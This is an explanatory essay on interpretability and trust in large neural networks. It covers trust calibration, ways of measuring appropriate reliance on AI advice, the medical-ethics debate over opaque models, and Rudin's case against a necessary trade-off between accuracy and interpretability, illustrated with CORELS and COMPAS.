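# Interpretability, accuracy and trust when people work with large neural networks

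## What do interpretability, trust and trust calibration mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an X-ray image or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. A training program, rather than a person, sets their values. It runs the network on many examples, repeatedly measuring the error and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

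Hospitals, lenders, armed forces and ordinary users now take advice from large neural networks, and the advice is often accurate. In many of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. A long-standing worry is that this person cannot see how the network reaches its outputs, and so cannot tell when to follow or overrule it. The usual proposal is to make models more interpretable. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. Researchers disagree about how much greater interpretability helps and how much it reduces accuracy, partly because they use "interpretable", "transparent" and "trust" to mean several different things.

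### Why the parameters are not an explanation

Some models are closed to outsiders because their owners keep them secret. Opacity is a different problem. People can inspect every number in an opaque model and still be unable to follow how it turns an input into an output.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on "blood pressure" gives the strength of the link between blood pressure and the prediction. A weight inside a neural network, however, usually connects two unnamed units, and a value such as 0.37 has no evident meaning apart from all the other weights.

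Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test of interpretability called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. A network with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications for one output, which would take a person nearly 32 years at one per second without stopping. The person would then have the right number, but probably no better idea of which parts of the input mattered.

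Lipton distinguishes simulatability from two looser kinds of understanding, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as the decision tree branch "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but nobody can give a comparable guarantee for deep networks. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others, so Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify a definition.

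### Simple models, explanations after the fact, and live displays

An inherently interpretable model is one that people can understand directly because it is small or well structured, such as a short rule list. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list, a very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead people. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

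A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. Other methods fit a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, retrieve similar past cases, or generate a sentence of justification. Developers can use these methods without giving up accuracy, but the explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they match the process that produced the output. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Such text can be plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions. He adds that people are interpretable only in this after-the-fact way, since they may use different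 processes to decide and to explain.

Researchers who study pilots, controllers and other operators use "transparency" in another sense. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives operators a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of their understanding of the whole situation. The display typically shows the system's current mode, goal, plan, progress, confidence and predictions. Explainability concerns the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after it has been made. For someone supervising a group of drones, a screen showing where each one is heading and how certain its target identification is would provide display transparency. An account, after landing, of why one of them took the northern route would be an explanation.

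The committee thinks operators under time pressure will decide mostly from the live display, because they cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high. Explanations then help indirectly, by improving operators' understanding of the system for later decisions. When operators have time to review a recommendation before acting on it, both the display and the explanations can affect the decision directly. None of this requires an inherently interpretable model. An opaque network can feed a clear display, and using a simple rule list does not guarantee one.

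### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve the person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most later work on automation uses this definition. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow.

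Lee and See acknowledge that the most widely used definition in the wider literature on trust makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is already an intention to act. They object that this mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that influences behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the reverse, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

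Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provided the standard names for two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Recent studies of AI advice mostly use "overreliance" for following a system when it is wrong and "underreliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

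### What calibration requires

Trust calibration, in Lee and See's definition, is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and may lead to misuse; distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. The aim is therefore a match, and more trust is an improvement only for someone who had too little. (They trace trust itself to information about a system's performance, process and purpose.)

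They add two refinements that matter for AI advice. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. A doctor might have well-calibrated trust in a scan reader overall, knowing that it is right about eight times in ten, but have no idea whether it is right about the scan on the screen.

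Lipton, writing about machine learning, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that if trust were only confidence that a model performs well, a record of high accuracy would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. Someone deciding whether to hand over control also needs to know which cases the model gets right. Handing over control adds no errors if the model errs only where people would too, but people have reason to keep supervising a model that makes mistakes they would have avoided.

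A questionnaire cannot show calibration by itself. A typical one asks people to rate how far they trust or would depend on a system, and averages the answers. Calibration also depends on the system's actual capability, which the questionnaire doesn't measure. A score of 5.8 out of 7 can't be called too high or too low until someone establishes how good the system is, and even then there is no way to convert points on the scale into percentages of correct answers. Researchers can partly address this by giving different groups systems of different accuracy and checking whether the scores change accordingly. This tests resolution across systems but gives no information about single cases.

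Scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = .425), so differences in score accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Measuring reliance case by case

To see whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to watch what they do with each piece of advice. Schemmer and colleagues built their measure on a two-step procedure. A participant answers, then receives the model's advice, then gives a final answer. The first answer is necessary because without it nobody can know whether the advice changed anything. They then set aside every case in which the participant and the model agreed from the start, since the final answer there reveals nothing about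 whom the person relied on. Two ratios remain:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was at first right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 yes/no cases. Both are right in 58, only the model is right in 22, only the person is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8. Alone, the person scores 70 and the model 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in the 8 cases where both are wrong, so they disagree in 34. If the person never changes an answer that the model confirms, everything depends on those 34, and the expected number of correct final answers is

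58 + (22 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR).

| How the person treats disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Final answers that match the model's | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 0 | 1 | 66 | 70 |
| Follows it in 60%, regardless of who is right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 86 | 76 |
| Follows it in 90%, regardless of who is right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 97 | 79 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows it in 90% where it is right, 40% where it is wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 91 | 85 |
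| Chooses perfectly | 1 | 1 | 88 | 92 |

If a new interface moves people from following the model in 60% of disagreements to following it in 90%, accuracy rises from 76 to 79, and scores on a trust questionnaire might well rise too. But these people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy rises only because the model is right more often than they are when they disagree, so every extra ten percentage points of indiscriminate following adds one correct answer. The gain stops at 80, the model's own score, when people follow it in every disagreement.

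Discrimination takes the pair past that point. If the person follows the model in 90% of the disagreements where it is right, but only 40% of those where it is wrong, the pair gets 85 cases right. This is called complementary performance, which means that person and model together do better than either does alone. It doesn't demand great skill, because with RAIR at 0.9 the pair beats the model as soon as the person keeps more than about 18% of the correct answers that the model contradicts. Perfect choice gives 92. No pattern of reliance can get the remaining 8 cases right, since neither party had the right answer.

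The column of matching answers shows that simple agreement can mislead. The perfect chooser ends up with the model's answer in 88 cases. The person who follows the model 90% of the time ends up with it in 97 cases but gets 13 fewer right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* by separating the quantity of reliance from its quality. They warn that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an intervention either, because an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people follow more advice.

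Discrimination also requires the model's errors to follow a pattern people can detect. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors have no such pattern, the best policy is to go with whichever party is more accurate on average. In the example, that means always following the model, which gets 80 answers right. Someone who instead followed the model in about 65% of disagreements, to match how often it is right in those cases, would get only about 76 right.

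### What studies now measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how experiments have put these ideas into practice. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used a procedure of two or more steps. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which scores only whether the final answer followed correct advice and departed from incorrect advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight underreliance. Most also collected ratings such as confidence, trust or usefulness, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance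 was appropriate.

The review included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many experiments on AI advice still depend on questionnaires or on simple agreement with the advice.

Papers can measure overreliance differently, so anyone comparing rates across them has to check which measure each one used. The traditional measure counts a person as overreliant if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. By that measure, even the perfect chooser in the 100 cases above would have followed 8 of the model's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 40%. Another formula, in the review's appendix, divides the number of correct first answers that people abandoned by the number of initial disagreements. The person who follows the model in 90% of disagreements scores 94% on the traditional measure and 32% on the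 appendix formula.

The two-step procedure also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's advice appears, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. They therefore analyse the setup in which people see the task and the advice together, although it doesn't show what each person would have answered alone. Experimenters can still score trials with correct advice separately from those with incorrect advice.

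Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI rather than a working one. Nearly all the measures assume that each case has one known right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. But a language model's reply may be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and Raees and Papangelis say that measuring reliance on such output is largely unexplored.

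## Why might an opaque model harm trust and joint work?

An operator who shares a job with a machine has to predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong, step in before the error does damage, and answer for the result. All four tasks draw on a mental model, a person's working idea of how something behaves and why. The argument against opacity is that people who cannot follow how a network turns input into output will form a poor mental model of it and so do all four tasks worse. Some steps in this argument have better support than others, and several philosophers of medicine think that a proven record of accuracy can make up for much of what is lost when a model is opaque.

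### Predicting what the system will do

According to RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of the difficulties of pairing US soldiers with AI, soldiers in the best small units instantly recognise each other's silhouette and gait in the dark. They learn this by long observation, without knowing how their comrades' brains work. Operators could presumably get to know an opaque machine in the same way.

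Research on industrial control, which Lee and See review, suggests that operators needed regular behaviour to trust a system, and an opaque system can behave regularly. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged their trust more than a large but constant error did. Trust could even grow despite a systematic fault if operators found a control strategy that compensated for it.

The National Academies committee worries that an AI system's behaviour will not stay consistent. Some systems keep learning in use, which changes what they can do and how they decide, so an operator's mental model goes out of date. Operators may have little time to retrain, and people may also use a system in situations unlike those in its training data. Suppose an operator has learned over six months that a drone's route planner avoids narrow valleys. If the planner then learns to use them, the operator will predict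 its routes incorrectly. The committee concludes that learning systems increase the need for both live displays and explanations.

This is the committee's judgement rather than an experimental finding. It applies less strongly to networks whose weights stay fixed between releases, because their operators can at least find out when a change is due. Interpretability would not remove the problem either, because people who use a short rule list that changes every week have to reread it each time.

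### Noticing errors and stepping in

A doctor might see nothing wrong in a photograph of a mole that a network classifies as melanoma. If the doctor could see that the network had reacted to a pen mark on the skin, they could disregard the classification. Without the reason, they have only a rough idea of how often they and the network are each right.

Writers on automation often illustrate missed errors with accidents, such as one Lee and See cite in which pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Such cases are weak evidence about opacity, because experiments in Lee and See's review suggest that people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. People who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, but people with nothing else to do detected almost all of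 them. Researchers got the same multitasking result with highly experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults. Making a model readable would not help people who aren't looking at it. Lee and See acknowledge that looking rarely may even be the right policy if failures are rare and each check takes effort.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) suggest in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that transparency may protect clinicians against complacency, because clinicians who can retrace a recommendation are easier to hold accountable for following it. They call it an open empirical question whether opaque algorithms make people more or less complacent.

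A system may also be close to the limits of what it can handle and be unable to detect this, so operators get no warning until it fails. The National Academies committee reports that specialists disagree about what to do. Some want more live information from systems that learn, because operators' expectations of them are more likely to be out of date. Others think people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it runs, and must learn about it beforehand in training or afterwards in debriefings. On either view, access to the model's calculations would not by itself warn the operator in time.

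### Answering for the result

When a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, colleagues and patients expect the doctor to explain how it happened. Some ethicists argue that doctors who use an opaque system cannot do this, and so cannot fairly be held morally responsible for its mistakes. This would leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody properly answers for the harm.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) rejects the argument. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, whose inner workings many of them could not fully explain, because they understand and control the machines well enough. The comparison is imperfect because a diagnostic network supplies the interpretation that a scanner leaves to the doctor. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) adds that doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input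 data are good enough, and that their responsibility includes preventing harm as well as accounting for it afterwards. This requires them to understand the medicine and the data more than the model's weights.

Durán and Jongsma also separate what to believe from what to do. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the prediction, so making the algorithm more reliable would not settle their disagreement.

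Véliz and colleagues object that an opaque system's recommendation may already include a value judgement. A recommendation of chemotherapy could reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient could find this out by questioning the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma argue that the threat to patients here is a lack of choice rather than opacity, and that a ranked list of treatments with their risks would restore the choice. This seems to answer the objection only in part, because a ranking still needs a criterion. However, a developer who chose the criterion deliberately can state it without interpreting the network.

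Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the strictest demands for explanation apply a double standard. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes their observation that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning, and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. According to Durán and Jongsma, the 2019 paper disputes that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A hospital that accepts a consultant's after-the-fact account has no obvious reason to demand that a machine show every calculation.

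The fact that people are opaque too is a good objection to demanding complete transparency from networks, but it does not show that opaque people and opaque networks deserve equal trust on equal evidence. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. A network would need some comparable backing. Doctors also have long experience of the mistakes that other doctors make. If a network makes different mistakes, it is not prejudiced to ask for more evidence about it.

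### What opacity takes away from trust

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

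When a model is opaque, people mostly lose information about its process. They can still judge its performance, because a hospital can count a scan-reading model's right and wrong answers without knowing anything about its weights. They also keep most of the information about its purpose, since the developer can state which patients and scanners the system is for, though training may have produced something slightly different from what the developer wanted.

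People also use each kind of information to infer the others, so lacking one makes the others harder to judge. Someone who understands the process can estimate how well the system will perform in a new situation and check whether the mechanism fits the stated purpose. Without that understanding, a doctor may know that a model that reads scans was right on 95 of the last 100 adults, but has little basis for guessing how well it will do on a child.

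Lee and See add that trust with a single basis can be fragile, and that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on understanding the other party's motives. Both findings come from research on trust between people, and Lee and See advise care in applying such findings to machines, which have no intentions of their own.

### The case for a proven record

If an opaque model still performs well, that may be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this is often so in medicine, and Hatherley and colleagues set out his case before answering it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Choosing a less accurate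 model puts their health at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit to offset that risk.

Doctors have also relied on explanations that were plausible but wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted that theory. There is also some evidence that the public shares London's priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

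Durán and Jongsma supply a theory of why a record can justify belief. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Medical staff may therefore believe the chemotherapy dose that a system calculates, without following the calculation, if they have good grounds for thinking the system reliable. The grounds can come from several places:

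- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it;
- the history of successful and failed uses;
- the judgement of experts.

In their response to critics they say that the list is open, and that a measure of the system's uncertainty could join it.

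They also argue that post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, are not enough on their own. People need some reason to believe that these explanations are faithful, and if the algorithm that produces them is also opaque, the same problem arises for the explanations. This objection is serious, but it applies much less to inherently interpretable models.

It is unclear how far Durán and Jongsma mean to do without transparency. Véliz and colleagues point out that, in the original article, Durán and Jongsma write in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency, and in another that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The response presents reliabilism as a genuine alternative that does not require opening the algorithm.

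### Accuracy is not yet benefit

Hatherley and colleagues answer London by his own standard, the health of patients. A diagnostic system helps a patient only if a doctor interprets its output sensibly and acts on it, and the patient accepts the treatment. A less accurate system that people understand might therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. Lee and See had similarly suggested that, for automation in general, simpler and less capable systems may sometimes be the better choice if operators can judge them properly.

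Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors alone diagnose 750 of 1,000 cases correctly, an opaque system 900 and an interpretable one 870. If the doctors adopt the opaque system's answer in half of the cases, without regard to who is right, they can expect 825 correct diagnoses. With the interpretable system, they would do better than that if they adopted its answer in more than 62.5% of cases, and at 90% they could expect 858. But if they adopted each system's answers at the same rate, again without regard to who is right, they could always expect more correct diagnoses with the opaque one. The reply to London therefore depends on interpretability making a large enough difference to what doctors do.

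As evidence that opacity might harm trust and joint work, Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform consistently well. Aversion is most common when people have expertise in the task, when they have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious regions for them to examine themselves. For the second group, understanding why the system picked out a region could matter more than the system's overall accuracy.

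Hatherley and colleagues add that even if clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers have reason to cater to it if it is widespread, so that hospitals will adopt the systems. This argument is weaker, because it equally supports training clinicians out of the prejudice. Their general point that accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes also applies to interpretable systems, which doctors can misread too. They claim only that the less accurate system may do better under some conditions. London's wording allows for this, because he objects to preferring simpler models when nobody has shown an offsetting benefit. Both positions are reasons to run trials that compare patient outcomes. London also assumes that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy, which some researchers dispute.

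### Where a track record stops helping

A model's record of accuracy is evidence about cases like those in the record, but two hospitals may have different cases or practices. Durán and Jongsma, who defend relying on such records, accept that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

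Conditions also change over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges the severity of cancer and has learned that patients from one postal district, which contains a toxic factory, tend to have serious forms. When a scan from one of these patients is doubtful, the algorithm rightly treats the cancer as severe. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still makes the same judgement, and patients have unnecessary operations. Tracking results may not expose the mistake, because after surgery it is hard to tell that a tumour would never have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. Their example also suggests, though they do not spell this out, that interpretability could help. A doctor who saw the postal district among the reasons for a diagnosis, and knew that the factory had closed, could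 discount that reason without waiting for a trial.

Errors on rare events barely affect a system's track record. If a condition occurs in one patient in 10,000, a test on 20,000 patients will include about two who have it. A system that missed every such patient would lose 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy. Testers can collect extra examples, but only of the rare conditions they think of.

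An adversary is worse than a rare event because an adversary looks for inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a hundred ordinary photographs of vehicles. An enemy who learns that a certain paint pattern causes the mistake can put it on every vehicle, and the classifier could then fail on all of them despite its 99% record. Lee and See cite a study in which failures due to sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, and they suggest that some systems should help operators distinguish enemy action from undirected variation. Interpretability might help by showing that the classifier reacts to paint, but it might also help an enemy who obtains a copy of the model.

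Those who think proven accuracy is enough have a reasonable answer to part of this. Hospitals can recheck a system at each site and after each known change, and developers can test it on altered inputs. Véliz and colleagues see this need for rechecking as a difference from aspirin, whose mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Rechecking deals with changes that somebody has anticipated. The case for understanding how the system works is strongest for unanticipated changes, provided the operator understands it well enough to notice that something has changed.

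### Lower trust and inaccurate trust

People who say that opacity harms trust may mean that users trust opaque systems too little, or that users' trust doesn't match what the systems can do. Evidence on algorithm aversion supports the first claim, at least for experts. But people also trust many things whose workings they cannot see. Lee and See describe operators who began with high trust in automation after reading only a written description of its purpose. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In target detection, more realistic images raised both trust and reliance on the system's cues.

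These results fit the claim about inaccurate trust better. People who lack information about process seem to rely on whatever else is available, such as an address or a sharp picture, even when it has no obvious connection with capability. Their trust may therefore be poorly calibrated, both overall and case by case. To show that opacity is the cause, researchers would need to compare opaque and interpretable systems, scoring good and bad advice separately.

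The two claims also call for different remedies. If a system is good and people trust it too little, almost anything that raises trust will improve results, including an empty explanation. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust and risked overreliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Such explanations cannot correct inaccurate trust, because they do not help people tell good advice from bad.

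## Does accuracy have to cost interpretability?

London defends opaque systems in medicine on the assumption that a model people can read will be less accurate than one they cannot. Where that assumption is false, hospitals do not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. An inherently interpretable model has to satisfy some constraint, such as using at most five rules. The best model under that constraint may fit the training data as well as the best unconstrained model, but never better. It may also do better on new cases, because an unconstrained model can pick up chance patterns in the training data that do not recur. The constraint could therefore reduce accuracy a lot, leave it unchanged or improve it, so researchers have to measure its effect task by task.

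### From Breiman's essay to DARPA's chart

In a 2001 essay on two cultures of statistical modelling, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally takes more complex methods than people can easily interpret. Statisticians in one culture assume a fairly simple account of how the data arose and estimate its parameters. Those in the other treat that process as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. Breiman urged statisticians to make more use of the second approach.

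Breiman also supplied the starting point for the opposite view. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) recount in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that he noticed many different models usually describe a limited set of data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later drew the trade-off as a chart of learning performance against explainability for its programme on explainable AI. The chart shows deep learning as the best-performing and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. It plots no measurements, and Gunning and Aha call it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They write cautiously that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance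 and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable.

DARPA's programme aimed to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It funded teams to change deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, to develop better methods for learning structured models, and to infer an approximate explainable model from an opaque one's behaviour. DARPA would have had little reason to fund the work on structured models if it had been convinced that the trade-off was fixed.

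### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which she calls a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like age, income or number of past offences. She finds that when such data are properly prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short rule lists or simple linear models.

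She objects that DARPA's chart has no units on its axes and that it is unclear which algorithms would produce it. It would be unfair, for example, to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. The chart also seems to depict an experiment in which several algorithms run once on a fixed dataset. Analysts normally fit a model, examine what it has learned, correct the data and fit again, and a readable model is easier to examine.

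Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the dataset. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, partly because this exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use only a few inputs.

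A model's accuracy in testing can also depend on a detail that later changes, like the postal district in Véliz and colleagues' example. Rudin cites a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. The word identified the type of equipment, not anything medical, so the network could become much less accurate with new machines. A readable model that scores slightly lower in testing might therefore be more accurate in use.

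Rudin also objects to keeping an opaque model and attaching a post-hoc explanation to it, because the explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it always matched the original model, it would be an interpretable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users do not know which cases those are. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, also distrust such explanations, calling them "fool's gold". But they think that choosing an interpretable model may sometimes mean accepting a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to face this tradeoff directly.

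Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and more knowledge of the subject. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to publish a formula that anyone could copy. She allows that some high-stakes task may require a completely opaque model, but says she has never encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk. Her experience is useful evidence about those fields, though much of the work in them uses the kind of data on which her claim is strongest.

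### The rule list and the proprietary score

Her most widely cited example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
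2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply the rule list in seconds. It predicts an arrest for a man of 22 with two prior offences, and no arrest for a man of 24 with the same record. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data.

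CORELS finds such a list by minimising the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe even on a fairly small dataset, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

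A short rule list also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is left out. With the rule list, they would see the omission at once. They would also see that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and they could object.

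The same case illustrates Rudin's warning that a model built to explain a system can reproduce much of its output while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

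The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it first appears. Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. Matching its accuracy therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from the model's secrecy, but not that a short list can match the best complex learning method. For that claim, Rudin relies on studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, across many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending.

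### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Semenova, Rudin and Parr try to explain why simple models so often keep up. They begin with the models that are nearly as good as the best one. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, a measure of its average error, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss in the class under consideration. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

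If the best model errs in 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that errs in at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all models in the class that belong to this set.

If many models are good, a simple one may well be among them. Semenova and colleagues make this exact by taking a large class of models and assuming that the simple models are a random sample from it. If the large class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, a single random draw misses the set with probability 0.99, and 526 draws all miss it with probability about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models are enough for a guarantee that holds with at least 99% probability, which also allows for unlucky training data. The number needed falls to 104 if 5% of the large class is in the Rashomon set, and rises to 5,156 if only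 0.1% is.

The guarantee is that the best simple model's training loss will exceed the lowest true loss in the large class by at most ε plus an allowance for chance. For losses between 0 and 1, the allowance is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of training cases and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 cases and δ at 0.005, the allowance is 1.6 percentage points.

The assumption that simple models are a random sample of complex ones is false in practice, and Semenova and colleagues call it artificial. They also give two more natural conditions under which a large Rashomon set implies that an accurate simple model exists. Small changes to a model must change its loss only slightly, and every complex model must have a simple one close to it. The second condition might hold if the complex models are linear and the simple ones are the same models with weights rounded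 to whole numbers, but there is no reason to expect it to hold between five-rule lists and neural networks that recognise faces.

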